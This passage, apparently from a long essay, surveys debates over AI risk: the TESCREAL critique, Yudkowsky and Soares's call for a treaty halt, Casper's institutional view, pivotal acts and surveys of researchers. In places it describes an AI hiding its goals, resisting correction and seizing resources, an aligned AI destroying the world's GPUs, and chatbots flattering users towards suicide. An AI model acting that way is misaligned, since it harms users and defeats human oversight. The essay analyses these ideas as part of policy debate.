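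*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains how Gebru and Torres connect these seven movements. They trace all seven to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists helped to develop, and point out that many of the same people belong to several of them. All the movements promise a technological paradise, and many followers also fear an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also find the eugenicists' prejudices in the movements, including a preoccupation with IQ. They argue that billionaires sympathetic to these ideas, including Thiel and Sam Altman, have funded much of the work on AGI.

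Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that does not depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry, but nobody can design adequate tests for an AI intended for any task, because nobody can list everything it might do. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. They add that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do.

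The TESCREAL thesis accounts for people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grouped Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen together because both think advanced technology could bring an almost perfect future and disagree mainly about whether AI will kill everyone first. Andreessen had listed "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideologies just as important.

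The thesis has historical support. Thiel invested in DeepMind, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, argues that fear of an apocalypse has driven believers to try to build AGI first. This fairly describes some founders, who decided that if somebody was going to build a dangerous technology, it had better be them, but it doesn't describe people who want nobody to build it.

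### Does it matter where an idea came from?

*Against TESCREALISM* calls the thesis guilt by association. It argues that anyone can discredit a view by grouping it with worse ones, just as people try to discredit moderate Muslims by grouping them with extremists, and that "an argument that can be used to discredit anything proves too much".

Whether a machine more capable than people would be hard to control does not depend on what Julian Huxley thought about eugenics. People with no connection to the Extropians also saw the problem much earlier. Norbert Wiener, whose books were admired in the communes of the 1960s, warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

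People's intellectual origins matter more when they ask for trust. A company that promises to build AGI for the benefit of humanity will have to decide what counts as a benefit, so it is reasonable to ask whether its leaders respect all of humanity. Bostrom once wrote on the Extropian list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He later apologised for a racial slur in the message but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. That is a good reason not to let him decide whose interests count, but it is not a reason to reject his arguments about machines.

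Critics also attribute people's concerns to their circumstances. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which describes the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, reports the accusation that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. This may be true of some of them, but extinction would kill poor people too. The accusation therefore shows only that wealthy people may be neglecting other harms and that their priorities need checking.

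A more useful objection, from Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that Torres confuses the beliefs people hold with the assumptions behind their arguments. A medieval peasant would notice that American Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech. "Liberal democracy" would be a good name for what they share, but it would be useless for predicting their tax policies. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will be enormously important, which explains why they argue about it so much but not what each wants governments to do.

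Someone can also belong to one of these movements and reject another. In AE Studio's survey, only about 25 percent of effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. The organisers of a much larger survey replied that the most committed members tend to put such causes first. Gebru and Torres's account may therefore fit the people who run effective altruist organisations better than it fits ordinary members.

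Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. If AI might kill everyone within 30 years, people should worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That holds when the risk is large. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which is worthwhile even without counting future generations. Lowering it by one in a million would save an average of 8,000, and a malaria charity might do better with the same money. A longtermist who counts trillions of possible descendants would still put AI first, so Torres is right that the philosophy matters when the risk is very small.

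People on opposite sides of this quarrel can also support the same policy. Brennan points out that Torres, who regards the TESCREAL movements as profoundly dangerous, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, whom Torres considers a leading member of those movements, wants much the same thing.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its results improve, rather than designing its behaviour directly, and that nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the finished system will try to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to acquire goals that only roughly match what its developers wanted.

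If an AI system's goals differ from what people intended, they can correct it while it is weaker than they are. A much more capable system could hide its goals, resist correction and take resources that people need to survive. Developers would then have to succeed on their first real attempt, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems. Many researchers who fear AI find this too pessimistic. They expect capabilities to grow gradually enough for developers to learn from each system before building the next, and they think today's methods may partly carry over to more capable systems.

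Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to sign a treaty and move the chips that could train more powerful AI to places where international inspectors can monitor them. They suggest setting the limit very low, so that anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 would need monitoring. They would also ban the publication of research into more efficient AI methods, because each improvement lets people build the same system with fewer chips. If a country persisted with a forbidden data centre after repeated warnings, they think the other countries should be prepared to destroy the data centre.

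Torres condemned Yudkowsky for proposing such strikes in 2023, because they could start a nuclear war. Brennan replied that governments already weigh that risk in other disputes, such as when they decide how much to help Ukraine. He added that a moratorium like the one Torres supports would also need some threat of force. Brennan is right that a ban without enforcement would stop only those who chose to obey it. But governments could try sanctions and export controls first, and a strike on a nuclear power would be far more dangerous than most of the help they have given Ukraine.

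Others with the same roots have considered even more intrusive measures. Bostrom came from a movement devoted to spontaneous order, but he has suggested that if a technology ever let many individuals destroy civilisation, constant surveillance of everyone might prevent it. Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man* asks who would want to live in a world without privacy, and whether people should avoid developing such dangerous technologies at all.

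### Can a libertarian support an AI ban?

Yudkowsky has called himself a small-l libertarian, and he favours faster progress in most technologies other than AI. Some libertarians on LessWrong make the same exception. Elon Musk, who is not a consistent libertarian but often complains about regulation, said in 2017 that AI was a rare case where governments should act before something went wrong. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and he also founded his own AI company. In 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models.

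The case for making AI an exception starts from the principle that people may risk their own lives and property without anyone's permission, as a mountaineer does. But a company that builds an uncontrollable AI also risks the lives of billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

None of the ways libertarians deal with risks to others would work against an AI catastrophe. The developer cannot sign a contract with everyone on Earth, people who dislike the risk cannot move away from it, and nobody would be left to sue or to learn from the failure. The remaining remedy is to stop the dangerous act beforehand. Protecting people from violence is the one job that even a minimal state has, so on this reasoning a ban would not expand the state's purpose.

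Robert Nozick's theory gives this argument a good deal of support. His minimal state begins with a ban on risky behaviour, so he could not object to every such ban. He required compensation for people whom a ban seriously disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive even though he might never have hurt anyone. But he thought nobody owed compensation to a person forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people.

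Nozick's rule would require compensating developers whom a ban put at a serious disadvantage if AI is like driving, but not if it is like Russian roulette. Supporters of a halt choose the roulette comparison, while Andreessen, who thinks AI will save lives, would choose driving or perhaps medicine.

Nozick also saw that his theory set no threshold at which a risk violates someone's rights. A pilot imposes a tiny risk on everyone under the plane's route, and a rule against all such risks would forbid flying, driving and lighting a fire. He suggested that the permitted probability might be lower when the harm is worse, but he gave no figure. Under such a rule, even a small chance of extinction could justify a ban.

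Other libertarians reject preventive bans almost entirely. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, held that people may use force only against aggression that has begun or is clearly about to begin. He thought anyone who claimed to be in danger had to prove it, since otherwise fear could justify restraining anybody. This rule would protect a laboratory that has harmed no one from a ban. It works tolerably for ordinary crimes because society survives the occasional mistake, but it could permit an experiment until no one could stop it.

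A libertarian who follows Nozick can consistently support a ban if she has good reason to think the risk is substantial. Yudkowsky and Soares's methods are harder to defend on libertarian grounds. Their limit would apply to someone who owned nine advanced chips and used them to study proteins, and would subject him to inspection without any sign that he meant harm. Their ban on publishing research would restrict speech, which libertarians protect as strongly as property. A strike on a data centre could kill technicians who had no say in their government's decision.

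Supporters can answer that inspectors already monitor people who handle plutonium, most of whom are also harmless, and that a narrow rule about chips leaves the rest of the economy alone. This justifies some monitoring, but not every restriction in the plan. People also couldn't escape a worldwide treaty by moving, which is what Thiel fears most. Governments could in principle repeal a treaty that proved unnecessary, while nobody can reverse an extinction, so a libertarian has to judge how likely governments are to ever give up the power.

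Many people who take the risk seriously want measures that stop short of halting AI development. Liability for harm, compulsory testing and Buterin's emergency limit on computing power all restrict people less than a permanent ban on large collections of chips. A libertarian who puts the risk at one percent might accept only these milder measures. Yudkowsky thinks they would fail, because he considers disaster almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

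## Is AI alignment a technical fix for a political problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop superhuman AI because nobody knows how to align it. Other people who fear AI think most of the danger would remain even if it were aligned. The computer scientist Stephen Casper argued this in March 2025 in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He had worked on alignment after reading a book by Bostrom, and he puts the risk of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent.

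Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if two conditions hold. First, no catastrophe can come from the wider system, where the choices of many companies and governments may add up to harm that none of them intended. Second, the people who control AI must be reliably benevolent and responsible.

Even if AI does exactly as it is told, people would lose most of their influence over companies and governments if every company replaced its staff with it, because they could no longer earn a wage or go on strike. Casper considers a gradual loss of power like this more likely than a sudden takeover by a rogue machine. The second condition fails if a dictator owns the aligned AI, because he can use it as a police force that never refuses an order.

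Alignment is a technical fix in Weinberg's sense if people offer it as a substitute for deciding who may control AI and on what terms, but it is ordinary engineering if they offer it as one safeguard among several.

### The nuclear analogy

Casper supports his argument by comparing AI to nuclear technology. He writes that the problem of "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved. Reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when the people who control them want them to. Yet nuclear war remains possible because rival governments own the bombs, and making the bombs more reliable would not change this.

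The analogy with nuclear weapons shows that a device can work perfectly and still be dangerous, but also how much the engineering matters. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch probably prevented one of them from exploding. Engineers later added coded locks, which stop a junior officer from using a weapon without permission. Satellites let governments check whether their rivals were keeping to arms treaties. These devices made political control of the weapons much easier, though they did not settle any dispute between Washington and Moscow.

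A bomb also has no goals of its own. Casper's comparison therefore holds only if developers can make AI about as controllable as a bomb, and Yudkowsky denies that they can.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, draws a different lesson from nuclear power. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises an article in which she objects to people who say that future AI is dangerous enough to regulate but that the harm AI does now is not serious enough. In her view, a society that cannot prevent AI from discriminating or spreading disinformation today is badly prepared to control more powerful AI.

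### Safety for whom?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, had made a similar argument in *Science* in 2023. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate". They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in this research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the companies, users and laws around it. Lazar and two computer scientists, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, also replied to a public statement on extinction risk. According to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, the three argued that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI rather than directly from AI.

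Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the field came to define the problem as it does. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that grew out of effective altruism and related movements, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members recruit people through online forums and career advice, forecast AI progress, publish research and offer prizes. A student can read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, take a job at an AI company and discuss papers on the community's forums without ever meeting a colleague who thinks the main problem is who owns the AI.

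A shared culture can spread a narrow view, but that doesn't show the view is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also report that community members work in policy organisations and that policymakers have sought their advice, so the community has hardly ignored politics. Critics have a better case when they say it consulted too few people about what governments should do.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a mathematical argument from AI alignment to argue for including more people. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe the argument, which he developed with Simon Zhuang. A person cares about several things, but the system she uses can measure only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a system that keeps improving what it measures will eventually make the rest arbitrarily bad, because it takes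 resources from what it does not measure. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics is the same if each thing matters to a different group of people.

A hypothetical AI assigns 100 buses to three districts, which start with 40, 30 and 30. If its designers measure waiting times only in the first two districts, the AI will keep moving buses out of the third as long as this shortens waits in the other two. Residents of the third district end up worse off than before the AI was introduced. The result is less certain if the districts depend on each other, for example because people from the first two often travel to the third.

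An engineer can easily add the third district to the measurements. But somebody must then decide how to weigh a minute's wait in one district against a minute's wait in another, and residents have good reasons to disagree about that. Engineers can use the mathematics to explain why leaving people out is dangerous, but not to decide how to divide the buses.

Anthropic tried to bring the public into a similar decision. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for an AI model and suggest their own. The researchers trained one model on the principles that enough people supported and another on principles written by Anthropic's staff. Valenzuela and Harding report that the two models performed equally well and that the public's version was slightly less biased on a standard test.

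The vote gave ordinary people some influence over how a model behaves. But the researchers decided how much agreement a principle needed, and a rule that requires broad agreement may favour the majority. The vote also did not cover whether Anthropic should build such models or who should profit from them. When Google DeepMind researchers presented a related project at the same workshop, audience members questioned whether a leading AI developer could give such a process democratic legitimacy.

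In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Pi (2025) argues that the narrowing starts earlier, when researchers treat AGI as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. She notes that societies have limited nuclear weapons and research with human embryos. She also prefers the French AI summit, whose organisers collected more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, to the closed meetings of experts at the British one. Her objection also applies in part to Casper, who expects powerful AI to spread almost regardless of what anyone does.

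### Necessary but not sufficient

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to Casper that hardly anyone in the field believes alignment is enough. He said almost every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and the danger of companies racing each other. Casper answered that he was judging people by what they did, and that many acted as if alignment were enough. His examples included most people who study how to supervise very capable models or how to interpret their internal workings.

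Byrnes also pointed to the community's actions. He cited MIRI's turn to policy and guessed that 80,000 Hours was steering about as many people into governance and public outreach as into technical work. He thought Casper's evidence was circular, because anyone who defines the AI safety community as the people doing technical research will find that its members do technical research.

Another technical researcher wrote that he broadly agreed with Casper, but did technical work because he was better at it. He gave almost all his donations to AI governance. His job is therefore little evidence of what he thinks is sufficient. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in Tech Policy Press, reviewed published AI safety papers and found that about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk. This shows that the research is mostly technical, but not that the researchers oppose political remedies.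 Some alignment researchers have also worked with social scientists on plans for broader research, as in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

Part of this disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that people in AI safety often talk as if the field were narrower. Under the simple definition, a lawyer who works on liability for AI companies is doing AI safety, and Casper's complaint is about the field's priorities.

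Byrnes mainly argued that alignment is necessary even if it is insufficient. Without it, he wrote, people will eventually know how to build powerful machines that do not care whether humans live or die, and building them will be very profitable. He compared alignment to the strictest kind of biological laboratory, which was worth inventing even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses in laboratories with weaker protection. He argued that one group should make good protection cheap and easy to use while others campaign for rules that require it.

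This comparison also weakens an estimate Casper gave in a 2026 interview with Shapira. He expected carelessness or malice to cause 10 or 100 catastrophes for every one caused by a well-meaning developer who followed best practices. If he is right, preventing all the honest mistakes would remove only about 1 to 9 percent of these catastrophes. But his figures are guesses, and some careless developers would presumably use better methods if these were cheap and convenient.

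### Can alignment research make things worse?

Casper told Byrnes that he did not object to alignment solutions existing, but thought leading companies gave them too much attention. By 2026 he had gone further, telling Shapira that he would probably halt research on aligning smarter-than-human systems with their creators' goals if he could. He made an exception for his own speciality, removing dangerous abilities from models.

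He gave the example of two image generators. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, with filtered training data and strict controls on what users could request. Casper has found no sign that any online community ever used it regularly to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Four months later another developer released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download and whose training data included a lot of pornography. People built on it, and sexual images of real people are now very easy to make without their consent. OpenAI's precautions had worked for its own model but could not prevent people from misusing Stable Diffusion.

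The example is good evidence that one careful company cannot make a whole industry safe. It is weaker evidence against technical work, because filtering Stable Diffusion's training data might also have helped. The methods for filtering existed, but no rule required the developers to use them.

Casper's other reason is the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because they made steam power cheaper. If alignment research halves the risk of each AI system but encourages companies to deploy three times as many, total risk rises by half.

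Whether this happens depends on how strongly companies respond. American road deaths fell by more than a third between the early 1970s and the early 2010s, even though the total distance driven more than doubled. Casper says it is plausible that AI is in the situation Jevons described, but he has no measurement of it.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher who fears extinction, argues more moderately that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. When researchers find better ways to make AI obey, companies use them to release products sooner, and an obedient coding assistant will help a user build a dangerous system if asked. Critch therefore wants researchers to have a "social model", an explicit account of how companies, governments and other people will apply their work. He does not ask them to stop. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is a much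 greater danger than misuse could think this through and still conclude that research on obedience is worth the risk.

Byrnes complained that Casper had combined two claims, that alignment is easy and that governance is failing. Byrnes accepted only the second, but Casper's case for halting alignment research depends heavily on the first. If alignment is hard and companies build superhuman AI anyway, halting the research would remove one of the few defences. Casper also wants to slow AI development with taxes and legal liability, and halting alignment research would do less harm if governments had done that first. Shapira, who supports a pause and thinks alignment is hard, begged Casper not to add the demand to halt alignment research to the campaign.

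### A decisive decade or a permanent struggle?

Casper thinks developers are probably already good enough at alignment. He cites several failures from 2025 and early 2026, in which ChatGPT flattered users, sometimes to the point of coaching them towards suicide, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and undressed people in photographs. Casper says researchers had known since the end of 2023 how to avoid all of these failures, but companies had not taken the precautions.

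These cases are relevant to products on sale today, but none involved a machine that could resist correction, which is the kind Yudkowsky fears. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that alignment would be possible if scientists had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to get only one try. Shapira considered this his main disagreement with Casper, who agreed that he expects the world to be more forgiving. But Casper added that if a sudden disaster did happen, he would still expect the cause to be somebody reckless who ignored known precautions.

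They also disagree about when the danger will come. Many people who fear AI expect a few critical years, after which humanity will be either safe or dead. Casper accepts that there may be a period of higher risk, but he doesn't expect any single decade to decide the outcome. He compares such a period to the 1960s, when the world got through a frightening time without ending the threat of nuclear weapons.

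A risk of 2 percent a year for ten years, followed by almost none, adds up to a total risk of about 18 percent, as does a risk of 0.2 percent a year for a century. In the first case, a technical breakthrough or an emergency treaty could remove most of the danger if it arrived in time. In the second, each generation needs inspectors, courts and honest officials, and no invention removes that need. Casper prefers institutions largely because he believes the second case is closer to the truth.

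A commenter on Casper's essay thought he had this backwards. The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align systems far more capable than themselves, coordination problems will change completely, because being smarter solves most of them. On this view, humanity faces a "crunch time" of a few decades in which much of the work is technical. Casper replied that such views easily justify harmful actions and seemed to depend on a small group taking over. The commenter denied this, saying that present institutions have no value in themselves and that better ones could replace them by honest means, as the internet and democracy had already changed how governments work.

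Greater intelligence should help when people want the same outcome but do not trust each other. For example, two governments might both prefer to limit their AI programmes, and a reliable AI inspector could assure each that the other was not cheating. Intelligence helps less when people want incompatible things. If both governments want to control the most powerful AI, a cleverer adviser may find a compromise, but may also help one of them win.

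The commenter also hoped that future systems would be "aligned with our preferences", but people disagree about what they want from AI, so somebody would have to choose whose preferences count. Here he comes closest to treating a dispute over power as an engineering task. Byrnes avoids this mistake by separating the invention of safe methods from the campaign to make people use them. Another reader thought both sides had failed to consider the machines themselves. He wrote that the problem with slavery was never "a lack of better chains", so if an AI has a mind of its own, controlling it cannot be the answer.

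### The pivotal act

Some people around MIRI proposed to end the danger from AI with a "pivotal act". The original definition, quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, covers actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", but people mostly used the term for a single drastic step that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual illustration, which he did not mean as a plan, was to have an aligned AI destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.

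A pivotal act would take Weinberg's preference for fewer decisions to its extreme, because one group would decide what everyone on Earth may build. It would therefore replace a political decision more completely than any other proposal in this debate.

Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the arguments for pivotal acts were flawed and that even intending one does harm. A laboratory that plans to shut down all its rivals by force gives those rivals, and every army, a reason to fear it. They may then hurry to build their own AI or attack first. He thought that, fortunately, the successful laboratories did not share the idea.

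In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same result together. They would take on the work of coordinating in exchange for less extreme risks. He admitted that this would require solving a great many coordination problems and that humanity might fail to do so.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example, a worldwide "AI immune system", would also require steps well outside what is politically acceptable. He thought the vague description concealed this. The reply is partly fair, because any effective ban on AI needs enforcement. But it matters who enforces it, because people can challenge a treaty in parliaments and courts, and governments can amend it, whereas a laboratory that acted alone would be accountable to nobody. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty.

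A pivotal act would probably also require more than one intervention. *We should think about the pivotal act again* asks what would stop people from building new GPUs after someone destroyed the old ones. The group responsible would have to watch the world's factories indefinitely and intervene again whenever necessary, so it would in effect become a world government.

Another critic, replying to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, called the idea of a pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", meaning that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. This is close to what Morozov meant by solutionism. People can enjoy inventing ways for tiny robots to destroy chips without ever asking how a few programmers could rule the world safely.

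A defender can still say that extinction would be worse than an illegitimate rescue. If a fatal AI were weeks from completion and no government would act, many critics might agree. But the rescuers would have to be right about both the danger and the alignment of their own AI, and nobody outside their group could check either judgement in time. People who want power also have a motive to believe that such an emergency has arrived.

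### Institutional reform and resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announces a research organisation called STABL and sets out a position that relies much more on institutions. It sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and political resistance.

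Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinists" for people who take AI's power seriously but not the obstacles it faces. They include many chief executives of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in AI as the main protection. The label fits the executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. It is less fair to critics who want a treaty, because a determinist in the usual sense would think no treaty could stop the technology. People at the opposite extreme treat existing institutions as fixed and expect AI to adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and they think too few people do.

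Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, and ask whether regulators could make them faster, for instance by doing some of the testing with computer simulations.

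They regard alignment as one of many defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they want society to be able to limit the damage when somebody misuses one. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is more resilient to hackers, whether or not the hackers' AI was aligned. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also points out that people have detailed plans for building and aligning superintelligence but only vague ones for preparing society.

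Resilience depends on people surviving to recover, so Yudkowsky's followers would say that it cannot help against a machine that kills everyone. Kapoor and colleagues' approach is much more convincing if disasters start small. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI is too different from other technologies for their approach, and that governance and technical progress on alignment are both urgent. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for alignment research, so the practical disagreement is over what share of the effort it should get.

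Both Casper and Kapoor's group want stronger institutions, but they would use them differently. Casper would tax AI companies and make them liable for harm, partly to slow them down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy time, but they object to making it a goal to preserve the status quo. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

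They also risk repeating the engineer's mistake when they describe institutions as "bottlenecks". A bottleneck is something to widen, but a long drug trial also protects patients from dangerous medicines, and a professional rule may protect people's jobs or privacy. Better methods could make some trials both faster and safer, and nobody would have reason to object to that. In other cases, a shorter trial would help people waiting for a cure but expose others to side effects that a longer trial would have found. Regulators would then have to choose between the two groups and explain their choice to both.

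## Do AI researchers and executives hold these beliefs?

Casper, Byrnes and Yudkowsky argue about AI in public and at length, which most people who work on it never do. Researchers, company staff and executives may also think quite differently from one another. Thousands of researchers have answered surveys, and one AI company has published a survey of its staff, but the evidence about executives comes mostly from their essays.

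### What worries researchers?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. Of these researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of respondents in an official survey of the British public.

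The researchers also wrote down their greatest worry about AI. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), careless or mistaken use (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or job losses (7.1 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term dangers.

The 3 percent figure may leave out people who think extinction is possible but put another concern, such as unemployment, first. Some closely related answers went into other categories, such as alignment and control, superintelligence, general safety and human disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, and probably less, since one answer could count in up to three categories.

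In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities and got a very different impression. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. But the two results are compatible, since someone can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry about deepfakes.

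The survey also predates the first reasoning models. Researchers answered it in June and July 2024, and some may have changed their minds since. About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are a poor guide to opinion inside AI companies. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI.

The survey's published response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis covers only 4,260 people, about 4.3 percent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who enjoy questions about AI and society were probably more likely to reply.

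### Do researchers distrust government?

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports how much these researchers said they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. Most Western technology companies got moderate scores, while Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries got low ones.

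Libertarians might share the researchers' distrust of armies, but they are unlikely to share their relatively high trust in the United Nations and the European Union. Most of the researchers were also willing to accept some restraint on their own work, with 59 percent agreeing that institutions should review the possible harms of research before publishing it and 68 percent wanting AI safety to have a higher priority. These answers are now mostly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT by three years. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to be academics.

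In a more recent Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts, conducted in 2024, 57 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that more experts worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Yet 53 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

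Many of these experts presumably doubt officials' competence but, unlike libertarians who doubt it, still want them to do more, perhaps because they trust companies no better. About 55 percent lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, including 60 percent of those at universities and 39 percent of those at private companies. Where experts work seems to affect their opinion of business, but it made little difference to their opinion of government. All of them answered before Donald Trump returned to office, and those who wanted Joe Biden's officials to regulate AI may be less keen for Trump's to do so.

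Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, about 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive. Bao and her co-authors also examined whether political ideology was related to these views. If they used a left-right scale, their results cannot identify libertarians, because people who want both free markets and open borders have no obvious place on it.

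There is better evidence for technological determinism among researchers than for libertarianism. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, though respondents had to decide for themselves what the term meant. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). So believing the technology is inevitable can lead people to want it sooner, as Andreessen does, or to dread it, as Yudkowsky does. This belief is not full determinism, since a researcher may hold it and still expect laws to determine who benefits.

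An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found attitudes closer to what critics call solutionism. Researchers tended to see the public as lacking knowledge, and preferred to involve people after the research was done. They wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science. This attitude lets engineers define a problem before anyone else has a say. It resembles Weinberg's thinking about technical fixes, and people can hold it without being hostile to the state.

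However, the same researchers wanted some limits on the industry. Two-thirds thought that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what the systems do. Only a quarter would let companies train AI on any publicly available text or images, and researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to require explicit permission from whoever made the material.

### What do Anthropic's staff expect?

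In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own employees and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes | 39% yes |
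| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | Over half yes | 5% of workers yes |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 75% on average | 28% on average, among workers |
| Does AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less? | 59% yes | 26% yes, among those who use AI at work |

The staff are extraordinarily optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but this prediction about machines doesn't commit them to solutionism, which is a view about social problems. An employee may expect AI to discover a malaria drug by 2030 and also believe that governments will have to pay for it, because the people who need it most cannot. She would be a solutionist only if she thought the discovery alone would solve the problem, or had never asked who would pay.

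The survey suggests that many staff expect AI to cause social problems. Employees who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about as strong among American workers. Sacher and colleagues did not find a distinctive belief among staff that the labour market would adjust on its own. Staff and American workers disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become.

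Experience may explain part of the gap. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. People who spend their days checking these agents' output have seen more of what AI can do than most Americans. They also chose to join an AI company, and many stand to gain if it prospers.

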